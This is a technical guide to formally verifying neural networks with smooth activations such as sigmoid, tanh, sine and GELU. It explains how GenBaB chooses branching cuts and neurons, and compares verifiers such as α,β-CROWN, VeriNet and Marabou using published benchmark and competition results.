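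Suppose a sigmoid's input z lies in [0, 4]. The lower line of the relaxation is the chord between the ends of the curve. At z = 2 the chord is at 0.74, while the sigmoid is at 0.88. The solver may then return a counterexample in which the sigmoid outputs 0.75 for an input of 2, which is spurious because the real network cannot produce it. Two shorter chords that meet on the curve at z = 2 rule out this counterexample, and the solver runs again with the tighter relaxation. Each chord applies on only one side of z = 2, so the solver may have to handle two cases, much as it would after a neuron split. The advantage of this method is that it refines only the neurons whose relaxation error matters.

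It is unclear whether Marabou or VeriNet is still maintained. Neither took part in VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026. *Verifier Backends*, an undated compatibility list for Vehicle, a language for writing neural network properties, lists Marabou as the only supported verifier, with automated tests. It lists VeriNet as a candidate for future support, without automated tests. Marabou therefore looks like the safer choice, but anyone considering either tool should first check when its code was last changed.

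### The Leiden assessment

The best independent test of how these older tools handled smooth networks comes from Leiden University. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They kept each tool's default settings to see what a practitioner would get without tuning. They tested each network's robustness on 100 images with ε = 0.012, and later repeated the tests with eight other values of ε between 0.004 and 0.04.

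Each tool had an hour per instance. Five ran on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory, and the other three used a GPU. In total, the experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

All eight tools accept ReLU. By König and colleagues' own descriptions, four of them also accept sigmoid, and three of those four accept tanh. Only half the tools are therefore limited to ReLU networks, although König and colleagues conclude that most are. The tools performed worse than the descriptions suggest. The table shows how many instances each of the four tools solved at ε = 0.012, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Each column has 600 instances from six networks.

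| Tool | Sigmoid, MNIST | Tanh, MNIST | Sigmoid, CIFAR-10 | Tanh, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 581 | 556 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 0 | not supported | 0 | not supported |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 306 | 319 | 538 | 497 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 305 | 0 | 338 | 0 |

β-CROWN is the method from which α,β-CROWN grew, and MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound tool that bounds several neurons jointly. Marabou accepted sigmoid networks but did not solve a single instance. König and colleagues do not mention the refinement method of Wu and colleagues in their description of Marabou, so the result may not reflect it. MN-BaB's description includes tanh, yet the tool returned errors on the tanh instances. With these failures, only three of the eight tools solved any sigmoid instance and only two solved any tanh instance.

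VeriNet's zeros on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with its method. The researchers ran the CPU tools through DNNV, a program that converts networks into each tool's format, and DNNV's version of VeriNet was older than the standalone one. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, most of the CPU tools' failures were errors that were related to the network's structure or had no clear cause.

β-CROWN's high CIFAR-10 figures are also less impressive than they look. Of its 497 solved tanh instances, 494 were counterexamples, which an attack can find without any relaxation of tanh. Only three were proofs. The MNIST results are a better test of proving ability, since 527 of VeriNet's 556 solved tanh instances were proofs.

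On MNIST, VeriNet solved far more smooth instances with one processor core than β-CROWN did with a GPU. A likely reason is that VeriNet could split sigmoid and tanh neurons and β-CROWN could not yet. König and colleagues submitted their study in January 2023, before α,β-CROWN's developers announced that they had extended branching to smooth operations. To allow for the higher price of GPUs, the researchers cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. Across all nine values of ε, β-CROWN had solved 5,193 of the 10,800 sigmoid and tanh instances on MNIST, and it still solved all of them with the shorter limit. This fits the explanation but is only suggestive, because β-CROWN also lost just 48 of its 18,955 solved instances on MNIST ReLU networks, and because some of the unsolved smooth instances may have ended in errors.

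The two tools also complemented each other on tanh. Judging by the published contribution scores, β-CROWN solved roughly 26 MNIST instances that VeriNet missed, even with the shorter limit. It added none on sigmoid.

Many more tools now support smooth operations. In 2026, nine of the 13 competition tools reported proofs on at least one of dist-shift, ml4acopf, ViT and YOLO, and seven did so on ml4acopf, which includes sines and cosines. The ability to split smooth neurons has not visibly spread. α,β-CROWN has gained it, but VeriNet, which also had it, has left the competition. No other 2026 team clearly describes it, though some may have it without mentioning it.

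### How to choose

1. List the operations in the ONNX file and count the inputs that vary in the property. A single unsupported operation is enough to rule a tool out.

2. Look for tools that accept all of those operations. Verifiers that follow version 2.0 of VNN-LIB have a command that reports what they support. The VNN-LIB project collects the answers in a database, and its free program vnnfilter searches them by operator. The database is new and records what a tool accepts, which does not show how well it can refine its bounds. Proofs on a benchmark with the same operations are better evidence.

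3. Start with SuperSimple, or with α,β-CROWN's bounds without branching, on an easy version of the property, such as one with a very small ε. An error at this stage points to an unsupported operation or a faulty file.

4. If the real property needs refinement and only a handful of inputs vary, try a tool that splits inputs. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA all do. If hundreds of inputs vary and the network has many smooth neurons, start with α,β-CROWN, because it is the only current tool with documented splitting for them. Vibecheck is the natural second choice on its 2026 results.

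5. Check the practical requirements before investing more time. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and a company cannot use PyRAT's free academic licence for commercial work. α,β-CROWN can be awkward to build into other software. Vehicle's developers rejected it as a backend in April 2023 because of limited compatibility and the lack of versioned releases, though that may have changed.

6. Run a few typical instances with a one-minute limit and again with a ten-minute limit, and compare the lower bounds in the logs. If the bound keeps rising, more time or a faster GPU may finish the proof. If it stops moving after the first few seconds, the tool is probably not refining the operations that matter, and a tool with a different method is a better use of the time.

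## How GenBaB splits a smooth operation

GenBaB still computes every lower bound with linear bound propagation. Its new parts decide which neuron to split and where to cut that neuron's interval. For ReLU, the only sensible cut is at zero, but a smooth function has no such obvious point.

A small function is enough to follow the steps with numbers:

h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1.

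The network has one input, x, and two tanh neurons with pre-activation values z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x. Its output is h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.5. The property to prove is h(x) > 0, which holds because the smallest value of h is about 0.20, near x = −0.53.

### The first bound

GenBaB begins with one pass of linear bound propagation and goes on to branching only if that fails. In the example, the pre-activation intervals are [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. The verifier needs the lower line for the first tanh and the upper line for the second, which h subtracts. CROWN's usual lines are

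tanh(z₁) ≥ 0.582z₁ − 0.199 and tanh(z₂) ≤ 0.816z₂ + 0.055.

Substituting z₁ = 2x and z₂ = x gives h(x) ≥ 0.347x + 0.246. The right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −0.10, so the first bound fails to prove a true property.

α,β-CROWN would not give up at this point, because it can also adjust the lines. Any tangent that touches the first tanh at −0.77 or further left stays below the curve on all of [−2, 2]. The tangent at −1 raises the bound on h to 0.08, which proves the property without any split. The rest of the example keeps CROWN's usual lines so that there is something left to split.

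This kind of adjustment already existed for sigmoid and tanh, and Shi and colleagues extended it to multiplication, sine and GELU. For a product, the verifier can use any weighted average of the two planes below the surface and tune the weight. For a GELU whose interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent whose contact point the verifier can move between two limits. Sine works similarly, except that the verifier first checks whether the chord is a valid bound and uses an adjustable tangent where it is not.

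### The pool of subproblems

Each subproblem is a complete set of pre-activation intervals, and the pool starts with the set from the first pass. GenBaB then runs the usual branch-and-bound loop. In each round, it processes many subproblems at once on the GPU and splits one interval in each, while the rest of the pool stays in main memory. An early version, described in the workshop paper *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2023), allowed any number of pieces per split, but the published algorithm always makes two.

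GenBaB splits the interval of a value, and one value may feed several operations. In an LSTM, the cell state goes into both a tanh and a multiplication, so one split tightens the relaxation of both. A multiplication has two inputs, and GenBaB can split the interval of either.

### Where to cut

The simplest choice is the middle of the interval. Shi and colleagues instead look for the cut that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines. For an operation with interval [l, u] and a cut at p, let L₁ and U₁ be the lower and upper lines on [l, p], and L₂ and U₂ those on [p, u]. The tightness loss is

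loss(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (U₁(z) − L₁(z)) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(z) − L₂(z)) dz,

and the best cut is the p with the smallest loss. For an operation with two inputs the integral runs over both, and for a value that feeds several operations GenBaB adds up their losses.

For sine on [−2, 3], the midpoint is 0.5 but the best cut is at 1.52, almost at the top of the wave, so the right-hand piece covers little more than the falling side. The difference can also be large for GELU, which has one main bend near zero and is nearly straight further out. On [−1, 3], the best bounding lines leave an area of about 0.75 between them after a cut at the midpoint, 1, but only about 0.43 after a cut at 0.

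Minimising the loss at every split would be slow, so GenBaB does it in advance. It finds the best cut for each possible interval within [−5, 5] and saves the results in a lookup table. During a proof, it uses the cut stored for the most similar interval. For operations with one input, GenBaB tries candidate cuts 0.01 apart, and the table takes up 4 MB. That size is consistent with interval ends also spaced 0.01 apart, which would give 1,001 possible values for each end and about a million pairs, at four bytes per stored cut.

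Operations with two inputs, such as multiplication, need a coarser step of 0.1 because their input intervals have four endpoints instead of two. With 101 values for each endpoint, there are about 104 million combinations, and the table grows to 800 MB. A step of 0.01 would make it roughly 10,000 times larger.

| Model | Time to build the table (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 49 |
| Tanh | 55 |
| GELU | 82 |
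| Sine | 112 |
| Vision transformer | 746 |
| LSTM | 761 |

Shi and colleagues call the time needed to build the table negligible because one table serves every property of the model. That is fair for a benchmark with 100 instances, where the LSTM table adds under eight seconds to each. For a single LSTM property, building the table alone would take more than twice the paper's 300-second time limit. The loss depends on the operation and its relaxation but not on the network's weights, so a second tanh network could in principle reuse the first one's table.

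The table's limit of [−5, 5] matters for networks with large pre-activation values. For an interval such as [6, 9], the table has no cut inside the interval, so GenBaB cuts at the middle instead. For [−9, 3], the nearest entry is [−5, 3], whose best cut is valid but may be poor for the wider interval.

### Which neuron to split

Once every candidate neuron has a proposed cut, GenBaB picks one neuron to split. It estimates the bounds each split would produce, using a rule called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS). Computing new bounds for both halves of every candidate would be more reliable, but it would take two passes per neuron to choose a single split.

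Cutting the interval of a value z changes only the lines of the operations that z feeds. The verifier already has a linear bound on h in terms of those operations' outputs, so it substitutes the new lines and gets h(x) ≥ A·z + c. An ordinary pass would continue back through every earlier layer. BBPS skips them by using bounds saved during the first pass, which already express z in terms of the network's input:

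a₁·x + b₁ ≤ z ≤ a₂·x + b₂.

With A⁺ and A⁻ again standing for the positive and negative entries of A, the substitution gives

h(x) ≥ (A⁺a₁ + A⁻a₂)·x + A⁺b₁ + A⁻b₂ + c.

The estimated bound for that half is the smallest value of the right-hand side over the input region. A full pass could give a different bound, because the saved bounds were computed before any splitting and treat each neuron separately.

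In the example, z₁ and z₂ are exact multiples of x, so the shortcut loses nothing. Suppose GenBaB evaluates a cut of the first neuron's interval at 0, the point with the smallest tightness loss on [−2, 2]. On the left half, [−2, 0], the lower line becomes the tangent at −1, 0.420z₁ − 0.342, so h(x) ≥ 0.024x + 0.104, with a minimum of 0.08. On the right half, [0, 2], the lower line is the chord 0.482z₁, so h(x) ≥ 0.148x + 0.445, with a minimum of 0.30. The same calculation for the second neuron gives the last row of this table.

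| Neuron cut at 0 | Estimate, left half | Estimate, right half |
|---|---|---|
| first, z₁ = 2x | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| second, z₂ = x | −0.10 | −0.14 |

BBPS therefore selects the first neuron, and splitting it proves the property. Splitting the second neuron does not improve the bound on the left half because its upper line already touched the curve at x = −1, where the bound was lowest.

BaBSR, the older rule that Bunel and colleagues designed for ReLU networks, uses a rougher shortcut that goes back only one step past the neuron and then ignores the linear term. In the example, this would leave only the constants, 0.10 and 0.45 for the first neuron and 0.30 and 0.23 for the second. Judging each neuron by its weaker half, the rule would pick the second and make no progress.

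### New bounds for the two halves

After choosing a neuron, GenBaB computes actual bounds for both halves, with the cut imposed as a condition. This matters for the right half of the example, whose estimate of 0.30 comes from x = −1. That input is outside the right half, which requires z₁ ≥ 0 and therefore x ≥ 0.

GenBaB handles such conditions with the Lagrange multipliers of Wang and colleagues. For any β ≥ 0, the quantity βz₁ cannot be negative on the right half, so subtracting it from a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound:

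h(x) ≥ 0.148x + 0.445 − β·2x.

With β = 0.074, the x terms cancel and the bound rises from 0.30 to 0.445. On the left half, the lowest point, x = −1, satisfies the condition, so the best multiplier is zero and the bound stays at 0.08. For a cut at a general point p, GenBaB subtracts β(z − p) on the right and adds it on the left.

The verifier searches for good multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues point out that any multiplier β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can weaken the bound but not invalidate it.

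### Why the other intervals stay fixed

When GenBaB splits a neuron, it narrows that neuron's interval and leaves all the others as the first pass computed them. The old intervals are still correct, because each half of the split interval contains only values that were in the whole. But they are wider than necessary, so their relaxations are looser than they could be.

If GenBaB splits the second neuron in the example at 0, the left half has x ≤ 0, so z₁ = 2x must lie in [−2, 0]. But GenBaB would still relax the first tanh over [−2, 2], and the bound would stay at −0.10. Narrowing that interval as well would raise the bounds to 0.08 on the left and 0.43 on the right, which would prove the property. With fixed intervals, the verifier has to find and split the correct neuron.

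Accepting this saves time, because recomputing the intervals takes a separate pass for every hidden neuron in every subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where recomputing the intervals can take ten seconds per subproblem. At that rate, a verifier that handled subproblems one at a time would finish 30 in 300 seconds. The paper's method instead updates the intervals from saved linear bounds in 0.3 seconds.

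Tuning the lines and multipliers separately for every hidden neuron would be even more demanding. Wang and colleagues calculate that the number of settings grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. If settings are shared within a layer, the number grows linearly with the number of neurons per layer.

Fixed intervals probably hurt smooth networks more than ReLU networks, because a ReLU needs only one cut however loose its interval is, while a smooth neuron needs more cuts as its interval widens. Branching proved nothing extra on two MNIST networks, and Shi and colleagues suspect the initial bounds were too loose.

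### When the search stops

In the example, both halves have positive bounds after one split, so the pool is empty and the property holds. If subproblems remained, GenBaB would keep splitting until the pool was empty or time ran out. The loop that Shi and colleagues describe does not search for counterexamples, so on a false property it would run until the time limit. A separate attack has to detect false properties.

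### How much each part contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the two choices on 12 CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with ε = 1/255 and 100 instances per network. They removed the instances that basic CROWN could prove or an attack could break. Their basic branch-and-bound version uses BaBSR, adapted to smooth operations, and always cuts in the middle. The table shows how many properties each version proved. A 4×100 network has four layers with 100 hidden neurons each.

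| Network | Basic | With BBPS | With BBPS and optimised cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
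| GELU 4×500 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Total | 361 | 531 | 558 |

Choosing which neuron to split with BBPS added 170 proofs in total, far more than the 27 added by optimising the cuts. More than half of the gain from BBPS came from the three sine networks, where the number of proofs rose from 24 to 111.

GELU networks account for 17 of the 27 proofs that the optimised cuts added, probably because of the shape of the curve. A cut near GELU's one main bend removes much of the error, and the middle of a lopsided interval can be far from that bend. Sigmoid and tanh bend on both sides of zero, so no single cut deals with both bends and the exact position matters less. The test adds the optimised cuts only on top of BBPS, so it does not show how much they would help the basic version.

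On the largest GELU network, BBPS alone proved three fewer properties than the basic version, and adding the optimised cuts only brought the total back to the basic version's. Shi and colleagues do not explain this result. Each round may take longer on a network with 500 neurons per layer, so that the verifier makes fewer splits in 300 seconds and benefits less from choosing them well. The saved bounds that BBPS uses may also be less accurate on a wider network. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because BBPS tripled the number of proofs on the sine network of the same size. The difference is only three instances out of 100, so it could also be due to chance in which instances were near the time limit.

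BBPS performs only slightly better than BaBSR on ReLU networks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 instances with a small convolutional ReLU network, BBPS proved 46.0% of the properties and BaBSR proved 45.6%. Recent verifiers combine BaBSR with a second score, based on the height of the ReLU's upper line, for neurons whose main score is tiny. With that addition, both rules reached 46.2%. The second score depends on the shape of ReLU, and Shi and colleagues leave finding an equivalent for smooth operations to future work.

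### Changes since GenBaB

The α,β-CROWN team lists GenBaB's smarter splitting choices among the tool's new features in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The team still relied on GenBaB in 2026.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) changes several of the steps for a network that controls a physical system. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, must bound the network together with the equations of motion over many time steps. Those equations contain terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading. A verifier like α,β-CROWN relaxes the cosine and the product separately, whereas CLIPPER computes bounds for the whole term on a grid of points and encloses it between two planes.

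CLIPPER can split the system's state at any time step as well as splitting neurons. For example, it can halve the range of possible speeds at step 15, which tightens every enclosure that depends on the speed and narrows the range of inputs to the controller. In its more precise mode, CLIPPER then recomputes the ranges for all later steps in each half, which GenBaB avoids. CLIPPER chooses a split by using the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each option would help. It cuts at the middle of the interval, or at the nearest grid line for an enclosure, so it needs no lookup table.

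Akinwande and colleagues tested these changes in two small experiments. On a model of a unicycle, enclosing whole terms took 12 seconds, compared with 88 for relaxing each operation with CROWN, but it produced a set of reachable states more than three times as large. The second experiment compared splitting the state at any step with splitting only the starting state, with 96 pieces allowed in both cases. Splitting at any step made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle, with 25% more time, and 1.7 times smaller on a problem of controlling a vehicle's orientation, with 15% more time. The researchers did not compare their gradient score with BBPS or their cuts with optimised ones, so it is unclear whether CLIPPER would benefit from GenBaB's choices.

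Splitting is harder in networks that learn their activation functions during training. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) describes a simpler alternative to adaptive splitting, which is to cut every activation curve into equal pieces in advance. This can work for sigmoid and tanh, which a few straight pieces approximate well, but it fails for activations built from B-splines or radial basis functions. GenBaB could place its cuts more carefully, but its lookup table relies on many neurons sharing the same function. If every neuron had its own learned curve, each would need its own table, and at around a minute per table, even a network with 400 neurons would take more than six hours to prepare.

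## Image classifiers with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU

Branching on smooth neurons more than doubled the number of proofs on one set of image classifiers but raised it by only 6% on another. Shi and colleagues measured this by running α,β-CROWN with GenBaB and again with branching turned off. The gain depends on the network's activation function, its width and probably how its designers trained it.

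### Older MNIST networks with sigmoid and tanh

The small gain was on eight MNIST classifiers from earlier research, four with sigmoid and four with tanh. The instances for each network are the first 100 test images, including any easy ones. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the largest ε, 0.015, lets each pixel change by almost four of the 255 brightness steps, and the smallest, 0.002, by about half a step.

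The table compares α,β-CROWN with CROWN, which uses its standard bounding lines without adjusting them; PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons jointly; and VeriNet, which can split smooth neurons. ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. The last column, the attack upper bound, is the number of images on which an adversarial attack found no counterexample.

| Network | ε | CROWN | PRIMA | VeriNet | α,β-CROWN, no branching | α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | Attack upper bound |
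|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 53 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 63 | 73 | 81 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 49 | 56 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 0.014 | 65 | 51 | – | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 61 | 31 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 24 | 68 | 30 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 44 | 52 | 16 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
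| Tanh ConvSmall | 0.005 | 55 | 30 | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |
| Total | | 371 | 444 | – | 553 | 585 | 766 |

On the sigmoid 6×100 network, branching raised the number of verified images from 62 to 71 out of 100. The attack succeeded on seven others, leaving 22 undecided. On the sigmoid 9×100 network, branching verified no images beyond the 62 verified without it, and 30 remain undecided. The best result is on the sigmoid ConvSmall network, where only five images remain undecided.

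Adjusting the bounding lines added 182 proofs to CROWN's 371, and branching then added only 32. The choice of lines matters even without adjustment. DeepPoly, another linear-bound method, uses different lines from CROWN for sigmoid and tanh. It proved 38 properties on tanh 6×100, where CROWN proved 18, but only 18 on tanh 9×100, where CROWN proved 44. A user whose first bound fails on a network like these should try adjustable lines before starting a long branching search.

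GenBaB proved more instances than PRIMA and VeriNet on every network for which those tools have results. The comparison with VeriNet is hard to interpret because VeriNet clearly beat β-CROWN on the MNIST tanh networks in the Leiden assessment. Here, VeriNet proved at most 31 of 100 instances on any tanh network, while α,β-CROWN proved at least 58 without branching. The two studies used different ε and hardware, and probably different networks, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

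VeriNet has no ConvSmall results because its commercial solver needs a licence for larger networks, and the vendor declined the researchers' request for one. The PRIMA figures come from its developers' paper. The table omits an earlier Marabou result listed by Shi and colleagues because one of its counts exceeds the attack upper bound. The most reliable comparison is between the two α,β-CROWN columns, which differ only in branching.

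### Why a loose first bound defeats branching

The sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100 networks were not trained for robustness, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this may have made the initial bounds too loose for branching to help.

A looser initial bound takes far more work to raise above zero, because each round of splitting can double the number of subproblems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first bound is −0.19 and each split raises the bound by 0.02 in both halves. Ten rounds bring every bound above zero and produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) subproblems. If the first bound is −0.99, about five times as loose, the search needs 50 rounds and produces about 10¹⁵ subproblems. A verifier that handled 10,000 subproblems per second would finish the first search almost immediately, but the other would take more than 3,500 years.

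Real searches are less regular, because some subproblems close early and some splits help more than others. But a single split in a deep network may achieve much less than in this example. A 9×100 network has about 900 hidden neurons. If they contributed equally to a total error of 1, each would account for about 0.001, so removing one neuron's entire error would hardly change the bound. A real split removes only part of that error, and GenBaB's fixed intervals limit the gain further.

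The attack results suggest that loose bounds, rather than false properties, are the main obstacle to verifying these networks. On sigmoid 9×100, the attack found adversarial examples for only eight images, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for another 30. Some of those 30 properties may still be false. Running a stronger attack would be a quick check before spending hours on a proof.

### CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training

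The large gain was on the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Shi and colleagues also used to test GenBaB's parts separately. They trained these networks themselves with adversarial training, which means training on images altered to make the network more likely to misclassify them. The attack altered each image in seven steps of ε/4, changing no pixel value by more than ε. They used ε = 1/255 for both training and verification.

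The 100 filtered instances per network are also the same. Each had 300 seconds on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

| Network | Proofs without branching | Proofs with GenBaB | Added by branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 58 | 30 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 64 | 21 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 50 | 11 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 49 | 24 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
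| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 60 | 56 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 35 | 33 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 22 | 18 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 82 | 38 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 65 | 32 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 12 |
| Total | 271 | 558 | 287 |

Branching raised the total from 271 to 558 of 1,200. Part of the contrast with MNIST comes from the filter, which removed the instances that need no branching. The same filter leaves 395 MNIST instances, of which α,β-CROWN proved 46% without branching and GenBaB proved 54%. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 23% to 47%. Even with the filter applied to both datasets, branching added about 8 percentage points on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10.

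Without branching, α,β-CROWN makes one attempt at a bound and cannot use the remaining time. Shi and colleagues' plots of proofs against running time show that GenBaB's branching keeps adding proofs as the time limit increases.

The CIFAR-10 tests are little help in comparing GenBaB with other tools. PRIMA proved none of the 600 sigmoid and tanh instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 157 without branching. This is surprising because PRIMA proved more than CROWN on five of the eight MNIST networks. Shi and colleagues attribute PRIMA's result to the difficulty of the filtered instances. They could not run VeriNet, again because of the licence, and did not have the code for the Marabou extension, so no other verifier that splits smooth neurons has been tested on these instances.

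The instances are public in a repository called *Benchmarks in GenBaB*, so developers of other verifiers can use them to fill the gap.

### Width, depth and activation

Width has the clearest effect. Going from 100 to 500 neurons per layer cut GenBaB's proofs from 58 to 24 on the four-layer sigmoid networks, from 60 to 22 on sine and from 82 to 39 on GELU. Branching also added fewer proofs in the wider networks: 18 instead of 56 on sine, for example. A wider layer accumulates more relaxation error and gives the verifier more neurons to choose from, but each split still reduces the error from only one neuron.

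The filter probably masks some of this effect. CROWN's bounds tend to be weaker on a wider network, so the filter removes fewer images as too easy and leaves more images with a large margin in the test. If GenBaB still proves fewer of them, the difference on ordinary images would be larger than in the test.

The evidence on depth is less clear. Going from four to six layers of 100 neurons raised GenBaB's proofs from 58 to 64 on sigmoid but cut them from 49 to 10 on tanh. This comparison is unreliable because filtering produced a different set of images for each network. The MNIST results are easier to compare because both depths use the same 100 images and the same ε. Going from six to nine layers reduced GenBaB's proofs from 71 to 62 on sigmoid and from 65 to 59 on tanh, while the attack upper bounds barely changed.

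Depth may make tanh networks harder to verify than sigmoid networks because tanh is steeper. Its slope reaches 1 at zero, while sigmoid's never exceeds one quarter. A sigmoid therefore shrinks its input interval to at most a quarter of its width, while a tanh can pass almost the full width to the next layer. This is only a tendency, since larger weights can cancel sigmoid's advantage, but it is consistent with the MNIST tests, where GenBaB proves fewer properties on the tanh networks even though their values of ε are much smaller.

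Sine gains the most from branching. Over an interval that covers several full waves, no pair of straight lines bounds the curve much better than the constants −1 and 1, which carry almost no information about the neuron's input. That may be why α,β-CROWN proved only four properties on sine 4×100 without branching. Branching splits the interval into shorter pieces, where the curve is much straighter. GenBaB proved 60 properties this way, mostly because of how it chose which neurons to branch on.

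GELU has the highest counts with and without branching, probably because its curve has only one main bend. GELU 4×100 has 18 undecided instances, the fewest of the 12 networks.

Differences in training may account for some of the gap between activations. Shi and colleagues trained the sigmoid networks at 50 times the learning rate of the sine networks, for the same number of passes through the data. Classifiers with different activations can also differ in accuracy, which the proof counts do not reflect. When designing a network for verification, it is therefore better to test a few small candidates with the intended verifier and compare both accuracy and proofs than to pick GELU because of this table.

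Shi and colleagues used adversarial training because, without some form of robust training, tiny input changes can fool a network and proofs are possible only for a much smaller ε. Adversarial training trains the network to keep the same answer under small changes, which should leave the verifier larger margins. The test can't confirm this effect, because it included no CIFAR-10 network trained without it. The MNIST networks also differ in dataset, depth and ε, and any of these could explain part of the weaker gain.

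### A residual network and larger changes

The tests so far involve mostly fully connected networks, which are uncommon in modern image recognition. Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on a small residual network (ResNet), a convolutional design in which shortcuts add a block's input to its output. The network has two such blocks and uses GELU, and they trained it adversarially with ε = 2/255.

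Branching raised the number of properties proved on this network from 24 to 74. This gain of 50 is larger than on any of the fully connected GELU networks, so convolutions and shortcuts do not appear to hinder branching. Shi and colleagues do not give the total number of instances, so the share proved is unknown.

They also tested larger values of ε on networks with four layers of 100 neurons. Each cell below gives the number of proofs without branching, then the number with GenBaB.

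| Activation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

Branching still helped at 8/255, a common setting in research on adversarial attacks. It more than doubled the number of proofs for sigmoid and raised the number for sine from 2 to 22, but it added only one for GELU.

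These columns do not show how the success rate changes for a fixed set of images. On sine, for example, GenBaB proved 65 properties at 2/255 but only 60 at 1/255. A network that is robust on an image at 2/255 is also robust on it at 1/255, and the proof at 1/255 should be easier, so the instances or the networks must differ between columns. The filter is one likely reason, because an image that CROWN can prove at 1/255 drops out of that test but may stay in the test at 2/255, where CROWN's bound is weaker.

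The GELU result at 8/255 is ambiguous for a similar reason. An attack breaks more images when ε is larger, so fewer than 100 instances may have remained. If only about 40 did, 35 proofs would be an excellent result, and branching could have added little. If all 100 remained, branching failed almost completely. Shi and colleagues do not give the totals for the larger values of ε, so a reader would have to rerun the test to find out.

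### Early competition results

The first two competitions included MNIST classifiers with sigmoid and tanh. In 2020, participants ran their own tools and reported the results, so differences in hardware and settings affected the comparison. In 2021, the organisers ran all 12 tools in a common setup on Amazon machines (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*).

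Three of the 2021 entrants that could prove properties list both sigmoid and tanh as supported: VeriNet, α,β-CROWN and ERAN, which contains PRIMA. A fourth entrant, DNNF, also accepted both but only searched for counterexamples.

Scores from 2021 are not comparable with recent ones. A proof earned 10 points, plus two for the fastest tool and one for the second fastest. A fast tool could therefore score up to 20% more than a slower tool that solved the same instances. A counterexample that a simple attack could find earned only one point, compared with 10 today. As Bak and colleagues explain, the organisers also subtracted each tool's startup time and counted any run shorter than a second as one second.

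### Competition benchmarks with a few smooth operations

More recent competitions have tested sigmoid mainly as one part of a larger ReLU network. Three such benchmarks, dist-shift, cGAN and NN4Sys, ran in both 2025 and 2026. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, by proof or counterexample, according to Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool has no result. The table omits SobolBox because it cannot prove properties, and ACT and Agate because they gave invalid answers.

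| Tool | dist-shift 2025 (of 72) | dist-shift 2026 (of 72) | cGAN 2025 (of 21) | cGAN 2026 (of 21) | NN4Sys 2025 (of 194) | NN4Sys 2026 (of 194) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 72 | 72 | 21 | 20 | 194 | 194 |
| Vibecheck | – | 72 | – | 20 | – | 184 |
| PyRAT | 71 | 72 | 21 | 19 | 40 | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 72 | 72 | 21 | 16 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA | 72 | 72 | – | 7 | – | – |
| n2v | – | 72 | – | 6 | – | 37 |
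| NNV | 54 | 57 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
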